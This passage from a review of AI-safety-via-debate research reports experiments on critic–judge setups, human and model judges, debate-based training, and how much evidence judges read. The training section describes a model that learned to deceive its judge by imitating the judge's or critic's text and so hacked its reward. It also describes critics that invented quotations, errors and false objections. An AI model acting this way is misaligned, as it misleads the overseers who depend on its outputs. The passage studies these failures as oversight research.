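The two smallest changes could be due to chance. The debater's lead in solving problems doesn't explain the pattern, since that lead is larger in the last pair than in the pair from the same family that gained 14 points. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less on its own once a critic had spoken. With only five pairs, this explanation is tentative.

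These results partly answer the objection about hidden texts. A judge who sees all the evidence can still benefit from debate if the critic notices something that the judge would miss but can check. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. In a preliminary test, questions from the judge had no significant effect either.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the latest evidence on human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text and no verified quotations. The human judges were not experts, and about half started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. They chose between two statements before and after reading a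 debate.

Among judges who read debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that read consultancies, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but it left the judges only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote gave the best result, 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the improvement carried over to related questions the debaters hadn't discussed, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

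Language-model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. Both started far above the human participants, so they had less to gain from debate.

### Training models through debate

These experiments all used either people or models that hadn't been trained to debate, but the original proposal was to use debate for training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did this with stories that the judge couldn't see, and found that models which won more debates also helped the judge slightly more.

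Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems with nothing hidden. The judge was a fixed, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One copy of the trained model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another copy, Bob, criticised it within a word limit. The judge then decided eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

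When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that imitated the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob as critic, the judge's ability to recognise correct answers stayed about the same, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lack of a collapse after the peak with debate is more useful, because an overseer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

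Debate did not make Bob honest, though. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because his reward depended on Alice losing. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his criticisms grew much longer and he won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly without reasoning first, Bob invented quotations and errors. In that setting, letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable.

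Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions improved but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. It is still unclear whether training through debate works on questions without checkable answers.

### How much the judge has to read

No published experiment appears to test whether the amount a judge must read grows as slowly with input length as Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem predicts. Such a test would have to lengthen the input step by step and measure how much the judge must read to stay equally accurate. The images in the pixel experiment were all the same size. In the later experiments, the judges read the whole debate, whereas the theorem concerns a judge who reads only a few bits of it.

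Several experiments varied the length of the debate instead. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues' language-model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got worse after that. These results show only that the judges didn't gain from longer debates about the same material.

Michael and colleagues come closest to measuring how much of the evidence a judge needs. Their judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story (about 970 characters) in human debates and 5.8% in human consultancies. If the number of characters needed in a debate grew with the logarithm of the story's length, a judge would need about 1,200 characters for a story ten times as long. If it grew in proportion to the length itself, the judge would need about 9,700. Repeating the experiment with longer stories could distinguish between these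 possibilities.
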